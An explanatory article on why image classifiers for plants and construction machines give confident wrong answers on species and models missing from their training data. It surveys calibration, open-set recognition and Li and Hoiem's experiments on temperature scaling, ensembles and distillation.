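# Recognition models and the species, vehicles and machines they were never trained on

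## What does it mean for a recogniser to meet something that was not in its training data?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a name for what it shows. It picks the name from its label set, a list that its developers fixed before they trained it. Phone apps use classifiers to name wild plants, and vehicle software uses them to tell a lorry from a bus on the road ahead. Most of the time, classifiers work on things their developers anticipated, but eventually somebody photographs something else, such as a shrub from another continent or a machine that went on sale last month.

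Pl@ntNet is a plant-identification platform built by researchers at several French institutes. Its label set contains 85,000 species, according to Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) in *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API*. A person or another program sends up to five pictures of one plant, and the service returns a list of species, most likely first, each with a confidence score. The list cannot include a species outside the 85,000, even if the pictures show one.

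### Labels, training and confidence

Developers build a classifier from labelled examples. Pl@ntNet's examples come from a stock of 18 million plant images with curated species names. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network, usually millions of them, so that the network's output matches the names on the training images as closely as possible. The developers keep some of the labelled images out of training as a test set, and afterwards count how many of them the network names correctly. A known class is one that is in the label set and has examples in the training data.

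People who use a recogniser on something that was not in its training data hope that it will generalise. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) say that a model generalises well if the rules it found on the training set also apply to the new situations its users are interested in. Under this definition, somebody has to decide which situations those are, and most of the trouble with new species and new machines starts with that decision.

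For each picture, the network computes one score per label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence. A small recogniser of building-site machines with three labels might return 90% for "excavator", 7% for "bulldozer" and 3% for "dump truck". It cannot assign any probability to "none of these" unless the developers add a label for it.

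Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the classifier is right. Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 photographs. If about 900 of the names are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 700 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers often summarise calibration with one number, the expected calibration error. They group the predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The failures that affect users most are confident errors, which are wrong names given with very high confidence. A calibrated classifier that reports 99% confidence should be wrong about once in a hundred times, so a person who sees "99%" will rarely check the name.

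A classifier's calibration depends on the pictures it is tested on. The same network can be well calibrated on photographs from French gardens and badly overconfident on photographs from Madagascar, because its accuracy may fall while its reported confidence stays the same.

### Li and Hoiem's two examples

*Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (Li and Hoiem, 2020) points out that developers' data is often limited by geography, demographics or the difficulty of sampling in varied environments, while their users collectively have far broader access. The paper gives two examples. Someone training a plant recogniser may struggle to collect samples of species that are not native to the area, and a customer may use a construction equipment recogniser on vehicle models released after the recogniser was.

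Li and Hoiem give each example a single sentence, as a reason to study the problem. Their own experiments used faces, pets, broad animal groups and everyday objects, so the two examples are not evidence of how often plant or machine recognisers fail.

They called an image familiar if it came from the same source distribution as the training data, and unfamiliar if it came from a different distribution to which the labels still applied. For a classifier that separates cats from dogs, a dog of a breed absent from training is unfamiliar. They excluded cases such as a photograph of a pizza, because neither label fits. In symbols, with x for the image and y for its correct label, the mix of images P(x) changes between training and use, while the rule P(y | x) that links an image to its correct label stays the same wherever the two sets of images overlap.

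The excavator and the plant illustrate different problems. An excavator model released next spring falls inside this boundary because it is still an excavator. But if the labels are species and the foreign plant's species is not among them, no label applies to it, much as no label applies to a pizza shown to the cat-and-dog classifier. The plant does look much more like the training images than a pizza looks like a dog.

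### When a right answer exists and when none does

A novel subtype is a variety that was not in the training data but still fits an existing label. An unknown class is one that appears in use but is missing from the label set, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish objects of an unknown class from objects of a known class that have attributes absent from the training data. They apply this distinction to self-driving cars and other machines whose mistakes can injure people. Their example of an unknown class is a dog that crosses the road in front of a car whose vision system learned its classes from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so the system cannot return a correct answer. Their example of unfamiliar attributes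 is pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures were all taken in summer.

What counts as success depends on whether the object is a novel subtype of a known class or belongs to an unknown class. A better classifier can identify a novel subtype correctly, and high confidence does no harm when it does. A new excavator that closely resembles its predecessor may cause no difficulty, and Ferreira and colleagues point out more generally that data unlike the training data are not always dangerous, nor are similar data always safe. Accuracy on an unknown class is zero by definition, and no improvement in naming can raise it. The best the system can do is decline to answer, or at least report low confidence. Ferreira and colleagues add that whatever a machine does after detecting such an object should not depend on a better guess at the object's name.

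Whether an object is a novel subtype or an unknown class depends on the labels as much as on the object. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that people define a recognition task and that different sets of classes make different tasks, even for the same pictures. For example, the standard research dataset Pascal VOC has 20 classes, while COCO, another standard dataset, has those 20 and 60 more, including giraffes. The same photograph of a giraffe therefore shows a known class for a classifier that uses COCO's categories and an unknown class for one that uses Pascal VOC's.

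Coarser and finer labels have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains a recogniser on European trees and a user photographs a California black oak, *Quercus kelloggii*. The tree is in the same genus as Europe's common oaks but is a different species.

| Object in the picture | What the labels name | Right answer | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| California black oak | Tree species of Europe | None | Unknown class |
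| California black oak | Tree genera of Europe | *Quercus* (oak) | Novel subtype |
| Excavator model released this year | Types of machine | Excavator | Novel subtype |
| Excavator model released this year | Individual models on sale until last year | None | Unknown class |

Developers can partly compensate for missing classes by having a recogniser report broader ones too. Pl@ntNet's service, for example, will return scores for genus and family as well as species on request. If a plant's species is not among the 85,000 covered, the answers may still include the correct genus. Broader answers are less precise, however, and a gardener who wants to know whether a plant is invasive learns little from the name of its family. Narrower classes leave more unfamiliar things without a correct label, so the problem is greatest in fine-grained recognition, which distinguishes closely similar classes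 such as species of one genus or model years of one car.

Terminology varies across the research literature. Li and Hoiem (2018), in an earlier version of their paper, used "novel" for images that still have a correct label. Ferreira and colleagues use "novelty" for cases where no label fits, and call the pedestrian in the winter coat a "semantic shift". Many authors use "out-of-distribution" for both cases.

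### Known objects in new conditions

Many recognition failures involve familiar objects that look different from how they did in training. A recogniser can miss an excavator model that appears hundreds of times in its training data when the picture is taken in falling snow, at dusk, or through a dirty lens. Ferreira and colleagues call this change in appearance covariate shift and trace it to sensor defects, such as noise and shifted pixels, and to changes in outside conditions, such as fog or darkness.

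Noisy images and unfamiliar objects also need different remedies. Engineers can filter noise out of an image, retune the camera or switch to a backup sensor. None of this helps with an excavator that was not in the training data, because the recogniser would find it unfamiliar even in a perfectly sharp picture.

Backgrounds cause a related failure. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a car classifier whose training pictures mostly show cars on highways. The network may learn to rely on the highway, which is correlated with the label but doesn't cause it, and then fail on an ordinary car in another setting, even though the training data included cars.

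A rough test for separating the cases is whether anything about the object would still be new if it were upright, in daylight, in front of the camera that took the training pictures. The latest excavator would still be new. An overturned lorry, which Ferreira and colleagues group with the pedestrian in winter clothes, would not, because only its position is new. Real use often mixes the cases. A recogniser that moves from Denmark to Kenya meets, in the same week, species missing from its label set, local varieties of species that are in it, and familiar weeds against red soil under stronger light. A fall in its accuracy after the move does not by itself show which of these caused it.

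### How the geographic and temporal gaps arise

A geographic gap is a difference between the places the training images came from and the places where the recogniser is used. It arises because people collect pictures where they are. Li and Hoiem give the example of a company that collects face photographs from its own employees, who vary less in age and race than the world's population.

Pl@ntNet draws on the public and has a much wider reach, but its coverage also depends on where its users are. Users photograph a plant and may share the observation, other users vote on the name, and an algorithm weights each vote by the voter's estimated expertise. Only observations with sufficient agreement enter the training data. A plant from a region with few users, or few who can name it, is therefore likely to enter slowly or not at all.

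A label set can omit most of the species in the region it covers. *LifeCLEF Plant Identification Task 2014* (2025), the overview of one round of a recurring research contest, reports that the contest's list had 500 species, twice as many as in the previous round, while the whole French flora has about 5,000. A classifier limited to that list could correctly name at most about one French species in ten.

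The temporal gap is the difference between the date of the training images and the date of use. A trained network does not change unless somebody retrains it, but manufacturers keep releasing vehicles and traders keep importing ornamental plants. The gap therefore widens every day the system is in service, and faster for machines with yearly model changes than for trees, whereas the geographic gap can stay constant for years if the recogniser stays in one region. Regular retraining, as done by Pl@ntNet, narrows the temporal gap each time, provided that somebody has by then photographed and correctly named the new plants or machines.

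### Why an ordinary test set cannot reveal either gap

Researchers usually make a test set by shuffling all their labelled images and holding some back from training. The training and test images are then random draws from one source, which statisticians call independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Li and Hoiem write that the i.i.d. assumption is convenient and easily satisfied in research but often false in practice.

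When a pool of labelled pictures is split at random into training and test sets, the test pictures come from the same places and years as the training pictures. Every test picture also has a name from the label set, because pictures without one never entered the pool. Pl@ntNet's main test set is a random sample of its 18 million labelled images, so it cannot contain any species outside the 85,000 on its list. Even a perfect score on it would give no information about how the recogniser behaves on other plants.

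Accuracy on a test set that omits unknown classes overstates accuracy in use. If a recogniser has accuracy a on the test set, and a share u of the pictures in actual use show unknown classes, its accuracy in use is (1 − u) × a, even if nothing else changes, because all its answers for those pictures are wrong. For example, a recogniser with 95% test accuracy would get 76% right in a region where one picture in five shows an unlisted species. The test set provides no way to estimate u.

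Developers normally correct an overconfident classifier using held-back pictures from the same source as the training data. As Li and Hoiem note, this procedure therefore does not explicitly deal with unfamiliar images.

Test data from another source only partly show how a recogniser handles things that were not in its training data. Bourel and colleagues also evaluate Pl@ntNet on two outside collections, one with 561 species recorded in Switzerland and one with 3,716 species from around the world. Such collections can expose differences in place, camera and how people take photographs. But the researchers first matched both collections to Pl@ntNet's own taxonomic reference, and before scoring the worldwide one they removed any observations they could not match.

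To measure how a recogniser handles things absent from its training data, testers have to include them deliberately. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (Goëau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025) describes the 2016 round of the same plant contest, which had 1,000 West European species and more than 110,000 images. Entrants also had to reject pictures of species that were not in the training set, a task called open-set recognition. To test novel subtypes, a developer can withhold some varieties from training and test only on those, as Li and Hoiem did with cat and dog breeds. To test the temporal gap, a developer can train on pictures taken up to a certain date and test on machines released after it.

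## Why does a classifier give high confidence to something it has never seen?

A classifier calculates its confidence by comparing its labels with one another. It doesn't check whether the picture resembles the training data, so a plant or machine it was never trained on can get a confidence of 99% as easily as a familiar one.

### From scores to percentages

Most classifiers convert their raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. If there are K labels with scores s₁ to s_K, softmax gives label k the probability

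$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division shares out all the probability among the known classes.

Suppose a model that recognises building-site machines is shown one that went on sale last month. It computes scores of 9 for excavator, 3 for wheel loader and 2 for bulldozer. The exponentials of these scores are about 8,103, 20 and 7, so the confidence in "excavator" is 8,103 divided by about 8,131, or 99.7%. The table shows two variations on these scores.

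| Scores (excavator, wheel loader, bulldozer) | Excavator | Wheel loader | Bulldozer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 2 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| −1, −7, −8 (10 subtracted from each) | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 4.5, 1.5, 1 (each divided by 2) | 92.6% | 4.6% | 2.8% |

Subtracting 10 from every score doesn't change the confidence, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. If low scores mean a poor match, a pictured machine with scores of −1, −7 and −8 matches every label badly, yet the user still sees 99.7% confidence. Halving the scores narrows the gaps, which lowers the confidence to about 93% but leaves the answer the same. Developers use such division, called temperature scaling, to correct overconfidence, but they apply the same divisor to familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

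The loss of information is easiest to see in a classifier whose scores are distances. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) discuss classifiers that represent each class by the average of its training examples and measure a new picture's distance from each average. Softmax turns each distance d into a term e^(−d/2). A picture at distance 1 from the average excavator and 13 from the average wheel loader gets 99.8% for "excavator". A picture at distances 101 and 113 gets the same figure, although it is far from both. Bendale and Boult write that a system meant to handle unknown classes needs probabilities that fall gradually as pictures get farther from the known data, which softmax does not provide.

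### What training leaves open

Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives the correct label for a picture of an excavator a probability of 93%, the penalty is about 0.07, and at 99.7% it is about 0.003. Widening the gaps between scores therefore still lowers the penalty after the network names every training picture correctly.

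Every term in the total penalty comes from a training picture. If the training pictures include no California black oak, no term depends on the scores the network would give to one, so those scores are a side effect of fitting other trees. Li and Hoiem offer the same simple explanation for the confident errors they observed, which is that training does not regulate the link between images and labels where the training data contain no images. This is plausible, but their experiments measured the errors and did not isolate the cause.

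Kardan and Stanley (2016) argue in *Fitted Learning* that training gives conventional networks well-informed borders between classes but doesn't confine each class to the area its examples cover. The area a network classifies as "excavator", for example, continues past the excavators in its training data.

Confidence also tends to rise with distance from the border between classes. Suppose a recogniser separates excavators from wheel loaders by one measurement, the length of the machine's arm relative to its body. Wheel loaders in the training data have values up to 1, excavators have values from 2 to 3, and the recogniser places the border at 1.5. If the gap between the two scores is 4 × (value − 1.5), an excavator at 2 gets 88% confidence and one at 3 gets 99.8%. A mobile crane, which belongs to a class the recogniser was never trained on, has a value of 6 and gets more than 99.99999% for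 "excavator", higher than any excavator in the training data.

Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, describe this overconfidence in support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates classes by placing a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Confidence is low near the boundary and rises with distance from it, so an unknown object far from the boundary gets a wrong label with high confidence. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, write that "uncertain is not unknown". Low confidence is usually taken to mean that the picture lies between two known classes, which is different from being unlike all of them.

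### Features that the network discards

A network reduces each picture to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and computes its scores from that list alone. Training directly rewards the network only for keeping information in the embedding that separates the known classes.

If a long jointed arm is enough to tell excavators from wheel loaders and bulldozers, the network may record the arm and little about what is attached to its end. A truck-mounted concrete pump also has a long jointed arm, so its embedding could fall among those of the excavators, even though a person would be unlikely to confuse the two machines. Two pictures with the same embedding get the same scores, and no later step that uses only the embedding can tell them apart.

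Bendale and Boult give a mathematical version of this concern. If a system drops some of the measurements describing an object and still gives known labels to some regions far from its examples, the size of those regions in the original measurements may grow exponentially with the number dropped. Their proof covers linear transformations, which are much simpler than a deep network. It supports the argument about discarded features but does not show how much a given plant or vehicle recogniser discards.

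### Hein and colleagues' result

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for one large family of networks, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every score is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

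The proof takes a picture x and multiplies all its pixel values by a number α. As α grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, meaning that a straight line cannot leave one and come back, so the line must eventually enter a region and stay there. In that last region the score of label k is

$$s_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

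where v_k holds the region's weights for label k and a_k is its constant. The label with the largest v_k · x wins once α is large enough, and its lead over every other label grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns an ever larger lead into a probability ever closer to 1. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence.

The theorem has several conditions:

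- The network must be piecewise linear. This covers ReLU and "leaky" ReLU units in fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or maximum pooling. The proof does not extend directly to the smooth units in many newer image models.
- No two labels may have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition.
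- The result holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are directions in which two labels tie for the largest v_k · x.
- Inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values cannot, because a pixel has a maximum brightness, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

The researchers trained networks on four collections of small pictures, generated random noise, and scaled it up by a factor α until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images because their pixel values were outside the permitted range. When the researchers forced the values back into that range, each of the four networks still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the inputs.

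The theorem concerns extremely bright versions of images, so it does not predict what happens when somebody photographs a foreign tree. But it shows that this kind of network does not automatically become less confident as inputs get further from its training examples. Some other designs do, such as radial basis function networks, in which each training example contributes less to the score as distance from it increases. Hein and colleagues proved that far from all the examples, the confidence of such a network approaches an equal share for every label, or about 33% each with three labels.

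### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, had already proposed a way to measure the problem. They call the space far from any known example "open space", and point out that a recogniser has no good basis for assigning a known label there. In their example, a classifier has learned a boundary between dogs on one side and birds and frogs on the other. It labels a raccoon as a dog if the raccoon falls on the dogs' side, however far it lies from the training dogs.

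For one class, they define open-space risk as

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

where f(x) is 1 if the system recognises x as the class and 0 if it does not, O is the open space, and S_o is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. The ratio gives the share of the territory labelled "dog" that lies far from any dog in the training data. If the label covers 100 units of volume and only 5 of them are near known dogs, the risk is 95%.

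A classifier with a flat boundary assigns everything on one side of it to the same class. Scheirer and colleagues show that the risk is then approximately 1 − (r/R)^d, where r is the radius of a ball around the training data, R is the radius of the larger ball and d is the number of measurements per object. With two measurements and R ten times r, the risk is 99%. With ten measurements, the risk reaches 99.9% when R is only twice r.

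*Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) extends the definition of open-space risk from one class to several by combining the open space assigned to each class. An ordinary classifier with several classes does badly on this measure because it assigns every input to some known class. Scheirer and colleagues propose training classifiers to minimise a weighted sum of open-space risk and ordinary error on the training data. Reducing only open-space risk would lead to a system that recognises almost nothing.

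Open-space risk measures volume, not the chance that a user will photograph something in that volume. Most possible combinations of pixel values look like noise, and nobody photographs them. The result also depends on a choice of how far from an example "open space" begins. Scheirer and colleagues describe their formula as only one theoretical possibility and say that computing it may be intractable. Even so, it covers something that test accuracy leaves out, since two classifiers with the same score on known classes can assign those classes to very different amounts of open space.

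### Cones taken for cubes

A test with simple shapes shows that a classifier can give high confidence to an object that is new but not bizarre. CLEVR is a research collection of computer-generated scenes containing cubes, cylinders and spheres. In *BAYES-TREX*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) took an existing classifier trained on these scenes, removed cubes from the scene generator and added cones, which the classifier had never seen. They then searched for scenes in which the classifier was confident that there was exactly one cube.

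The search started from a scene, changed details such as an object's position or colour, and favoured changes that brought the classifier's confidence close to 100%. It found scenes with no cubes for which the classifier's average confidence in "one cube" was 98.3%. Similar searches produced 96.9% for "one sphere" and 95.9% for "one cylinder". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence the answer, confirmed that the classifier had mistaken cones for cubes.

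Booth and colleagues were looking for confident mistakes, so their results show that such scenes exist, but the percentages don't measure how common they are. The classifier was also only about 60% accurate on ordinary scenes. It made confident mistakes on familiar shapes too. In a scene with three cylinders and two spheres, it gave 93.5% confidence to there being one cube, and removing a red metal cylinder lowered that figure to 29%. The results with cones therefore don't prove that novelty alone caused the errors.

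In a second experiment, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier on small pictures of pullovers, dresses, sandals, shirts and ankle boots, then searched through generated pictures of other items. The classifier confidently took sneakers for sandals and ankle boots, which is understandable, but it also took some bags for sandals, shirts and ankle boots. Its average confidence in the pictures the search found was above 99% for every label.

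### Why near relatives are harder to catch

A classifier can give high confidence to an unfamiliar object that is closely related to a known class, because the object has most of that class's features. In a recogniser of European trees, for example, an unfamiliar oak is likely to share its leaf shape and bark with a known oak. Its embedding may lie among the known oak's training examples, where high confidence is normally justified and the embedding's distance from those examples is not unusual. An unrelated object, such as a pizza, often has a few features of several known classes but not many of any one, which can leave the scores close together.

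Hein and colleagues' tests on digit recognition show the gradient in confidence. They trained one network on handwritten digits in the usual way and a second with noise as half of each batch. Training pushed the second network towards equal probabilities for all ten labels, both on the noise and on the nearby variations that produced the most confidence. They then gave both networks other kinds of pictures, for which none of the labels was correct. The table gives the average confidence of each network.

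| Pictures | Usual training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (known classes) | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| Clothes | 65.4% | 23.9% |
| Grey photographs of animals and vehicles | 49.2% | 10.1% |
| Random noise | 46.3% | 10.0% |

Training with noise lowered the digit network's confidence on photographs to almost 10%, the lowest possible with ten labels, but barely changed its confidence on letters. Some letters, such as O, look so much like digits that even a person would need context to tell them apart. But the same pattern appeared with colour photographs. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 76.4% on pictures from a collection of 100 other classes, both before and after training with noise, while its average on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%.

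Similarity to the known classes does not fully explain high confidence. Before the special training, the network was slightly more confident about the house numbers than about the 100 other classes, although house numbers look much less like animals and vehicles. Under ordinary training, an unrelated object can still happen to fall deep inside the region the network assigns to a known class. The more consistent finding is that overconfidence is harder to correct for classes that resemble the known ones, because a change that lowers confidence on them is liable to lower it on the known classes too.

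### Is high confidence harmless when the label still fits?

Overconfidence can matter even when a new object belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, because the classifier can still choose the wrong label. High confidence does no harm when it calls a new excavator an excavator, but a new excavator with wheels, a short arm and a large front bucket may get 99% for "wheel loader".

High confidence can be unreliable on unfamiliar pictures even when one of the classifier's labels is correct. Li and Hoiem tested only pictures of this kind. One of their classifiers learned to label faces by gender from people aged 18 to 59. When it reported at least 99% confidence, it was 12 times more likely to be wrong about people outside that age range than about people within it. The size of the effect may be different for other subjects, such as excavators.

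However, the objection is right that lowering the confidence can be a better remedy than rejecting every unfamiliar picture. Suppose a recogniser correctly names 950 out of 1,000 photographs of new excavator models and reports 99% confidence on all of them. Rejecting them all would throw away 950 correct answers to avoid 50 errors, whereas reporting 95% would make the confidence accurate on average. But if the recogniser has no label for concrete pumps, every answer it can give for 1,000 photographs of them is wrong, and the accurate confidence is zero. If it gives the pumps the same scores as the excavators, it cannot report 95% for the excavators and zero for the pumps.

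## How many more confident errors do unfamiliar subtypes cause?

When a classifier reports at least 99% confidence, it can be 6 to 13 times as likely to be wrong about an unfamiliar subtype as about a familiar one. Li and Hoiem found ratios in this range in three of their four experiments. The ratio was 2.5 in the fourth, where the unfamiliar pictures differed only in who had collected them and when.

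Li (2018) described an early version of the experiments in *G-Distillation* and proposed the method of that name as the solution. Li and Hoiem later retitled the paper, recommended a different method, and published the paper at a conference in 2020. The figures below come from a preprint with the later title.

### Four experiments

In each experiment, Li and Hoiem divided labelled pictures into a familiar and an unfamiliar set. They trained a network on part of the familiar set, then tested it on the rest of that set and on the unfamiliar one. They used no unfamiliar pictures to train the network or choose settings.

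- For gender recognition, they used a collection of 15,699 faces. People aged 18 to 59 were familiar, and anyone younger or older was unfamiliar.
- For telling cats from dogs, 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds were familiar. Another 5 dog breeds and 3 cat breeds were unfamiliar.
- For sorting animals into mammals, birds, fishes and herptiles (reptiles and amphibians), they took pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. Half of the subclasses in each group were familiar and half unfamiliar.
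- For detecting which of 20 kinds of object a picture contains, Pascal VOC was familiar, and COCO's pictures of the same 20 classes were unfamiliar.

The age, breed and subclass experiments simulate the situation of a developer whose data cover only part of each class. The two sets in the object experiment differ much less, because both came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and their makers used similar methods.

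The researchers used ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, which they first trained on photographs of places and then adapted to each task. They repeated most of the experiments ten times and averaged the results.

### Measuring confident errors

Li and Hoiem devised a measure called E99, the error rate among answers with at least 99% confidence. If a classifier gives 500 such answers and 30 are wrong, its E99 is 6%. A well-calibrated classifier should have an E99 below 1%.

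They also used expected calibration error (ECE). For N answers grouped by confidence into B₁ to B_J, the formula is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

where |B_j| is the number of answers in a group, acc is the share of them that are correct and conf is their average confidence. Suppose half of a classifier's answers have an average confidence of 99% and are right 95% of the time, while the other half average 80% and are right 70% of the time. The gaps are 4 and 10 points, so the ECE is 7 points. Because ECE averages over all answers, a moderate value can conceal a poor record at the very top of the scale.

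The table gives the results for a single network with no correction to its confidence. Each cell shows the figure for familiar subtypes, then the figure for unfamiliar ones.

| Task | E99 | All errors | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.47% → 6.0% | 2.8% → 14.7% | 1.3 → 10.9 |
| Cat or dog | 0.39% → 5.3% | 1.6% → 9.5% | 1.0 → 7.8 |
| Animal groups | 1.3% → 8.7% | 10.4% → 29.1% | 4.8 → 18.7 |
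| Objects | 0.22% → 0.55% | 19.5% → 45.5% | 0.5 → 1.0 |

Errors of every kind became more common on unfamiliar pictures, but confident errors increased most. In the gender, pet and animal experiments, the overall error rate rose by a factor of between 3 and 6, and E99 rose by more than twice as much. The networks were overconfident on these pictures as well as less accurate. Their most confident answers were still wrong less often than their answers overall. For unfamiliar animals, 8.7% of answers given with at least 99% confidence were wrong, compared with 29.1% of all answers.

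For the object task, the "all errors" column is 100% minus mean average precision, a score for how well the network ranks pictures by whether they contain each object. Li and Hoiem suggest that this score worsened partly because each kind of object is rarer in COCO. Most of the 20 objects are absent from any one picture, so many of the confident answers were probably easy, such as "no aeroplane", which would keep E99 low in both collections.

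E99 is the error rate among answers that reach 99% confidence, so the number of confident errors also depends on how many answers reach that level. Suppose 90 out of 100 answers do so on familiar faces but only 70 out of 100 on unfamiliar ones. With the E99 figures for gender, confident errors would rise from about 0.4 to 4.2 per 100 photographs, a factor of 10, while E99 itself rises by a factor of 13. Li and Hoiem do not report how many answers reached 99% confidence, so the actual increase is unknown.

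### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the network's scores by a temperature T. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest average penalty, −ln p, on familiar pictures they held back from training. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing its answers.

Even so, temperature scaling cut E99 on unfamiliar animals from 8.7% to 2.6%. The table shows E99 on unfamiliar pictures for the main methods Li and Hoiem tried. The distillation figures are for networks without temperature scaling.

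| Method | Gender | Cat or dog | Animal groups | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 6.0% | 5.3% | 8.7% | 0.55% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.52% |
| Novelty-weighted scaling | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.52% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.9% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 0.46% |
| Ensemble of ten, with temperature scaling | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.44% |
| Distillation | 0.24% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 0.33% |
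| G-distillation | 0.12% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 0.32% |

Temperature scaling left E99 above 2% in the gender, pet and animal experiments because a T chosen on familiar pictures is too low for unfamiliar ones. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a classifier has two labels and the gap between their scores is 5 on every picture, which gives 99.3% confidence. The average penalty is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, a, so the best temperature is

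$$T = \frac{5}{\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

If the classifier is right about 97% of familiar pictures but only 85% of unfamiliar ones, the best T is 1.4 for the familiar pictures and 2.9 for the unfamiliar ones. A developer who has only familiar pictures will choose 1.4, and the classifier will then report 97% confidence on both kinds, which is 12 points too high for the unfamiliar ones.

Li and Hoiem saw the same pattern when they tried a range of temperatures. Raising the temperature T beyond the chosen value generally reduced the penalty on unfamiliar pictures and did little harm on familiar ones. They suggest that developers collect a small extra validation set, sampled differently from the training data. For a machine recogniser, that might mean a few hundred photographs taken in another country or showing newer machines.

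Lowering E99 with temperature scaling also leaves more answers to check, which the table does not show. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers reach 99% confidence before scaling and 52 of those are wrong, an E99 of 8.7%. After scaling, 190 answers reach 99% and 5 of those are wrong, an E99 of 2.6%. A person who checks every answer below 99% now has 810 to check instead of 400.

*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) reports how many specimens a classifier of diatoms, which are microscopic algae, referred to an expert. After temperature scaling with T = 2.12, the classifier referred every specimen below 93.4% confidence, or 33.8% of the total. For the remaining specimens, it scored 99.01% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications and averages them over species. It referred every specimen of three rare species, each of which made up less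 than 0.3% of the training data. Because the training data included those species, the result does not show that the classifier would as reliably refer specimens of a species absent from that data.

### Ensembles and distillation

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. Li and Hoiem trained ten networks on the same pictures from different random starting points. Such networks mostly agree on familiar pictures but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, where training did not determine their scores, and averaging then lowers the confidence. If seven networks are 99.5% confident that a new machine is an excavator and three are equally confident that it is a wheel loader, the ensemble reports about 70% for "excavator".

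The ensemble worked best overall when combined with temperature scaling. On unfamiliar animals, it lowered E99 from 8.7% to 1.3% and ECE from 18.7 to 8.0 points. The label error (the share of wrong names) fell only from 29.1% to 27.4%, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence in wrong names. On unfamiliar faces, the ensemble didn't reduce the label error.

Running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one, which matters on a phone or in a vehicle. Distillation is meant to avoid this by training a single network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities. Ordinary distillation uses only the training pictures, so the new network isn't trained to match the ensemble's uncertainty about other pictures. G-distillation adds unlabelled pictures from a related collection, such as celebrity faces for the gender task.

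Li proposed G-distillation in 2018 as a simple solution. It had the lowest E99 of any method on unfamiliar faces, 0.12%, but on unfamiliar animals its E99 was 3.4%, worse than temperature scaling alone. In the later paper, Li and Hoiem concluded that neither form of distillation consistently beat temperature scaling. They suggest that a collection of extra pictures cannot cover the possible unfamiliar ones densely enough.

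Novelty-weighted scaling raises the temperature for pictures that look unusual. The temperature for picture x is

$$T(x) = T_0 + T_1 \times \text{novelty}(x)$$

where a separate detector supplies the novelty score. In practice the fitting procedure usually set T₁ to zero, which turns the method back into ordinary temperature scaling. The held-back pictures were all familiar and gave it little reason to do anything else. When Li and Hoiem deliberately broke their own rule and tuned the methods on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar faces, novelty-weighted scaling achieved a lower penalty than the ensemble (0.297 against 0.313). The detector's score was useful, but a developer without unfamiliar pictures had no way to learn how much weight to give it.

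### What the experiments leave out

Li and Hoiem tested no construction machines. Potted plants were the only plants among the 20 kinds of object, and the network never had to identify their species. Every unfamiliar picture had a correct label among the available answers, so the results don't include an error rate for unknown classes.

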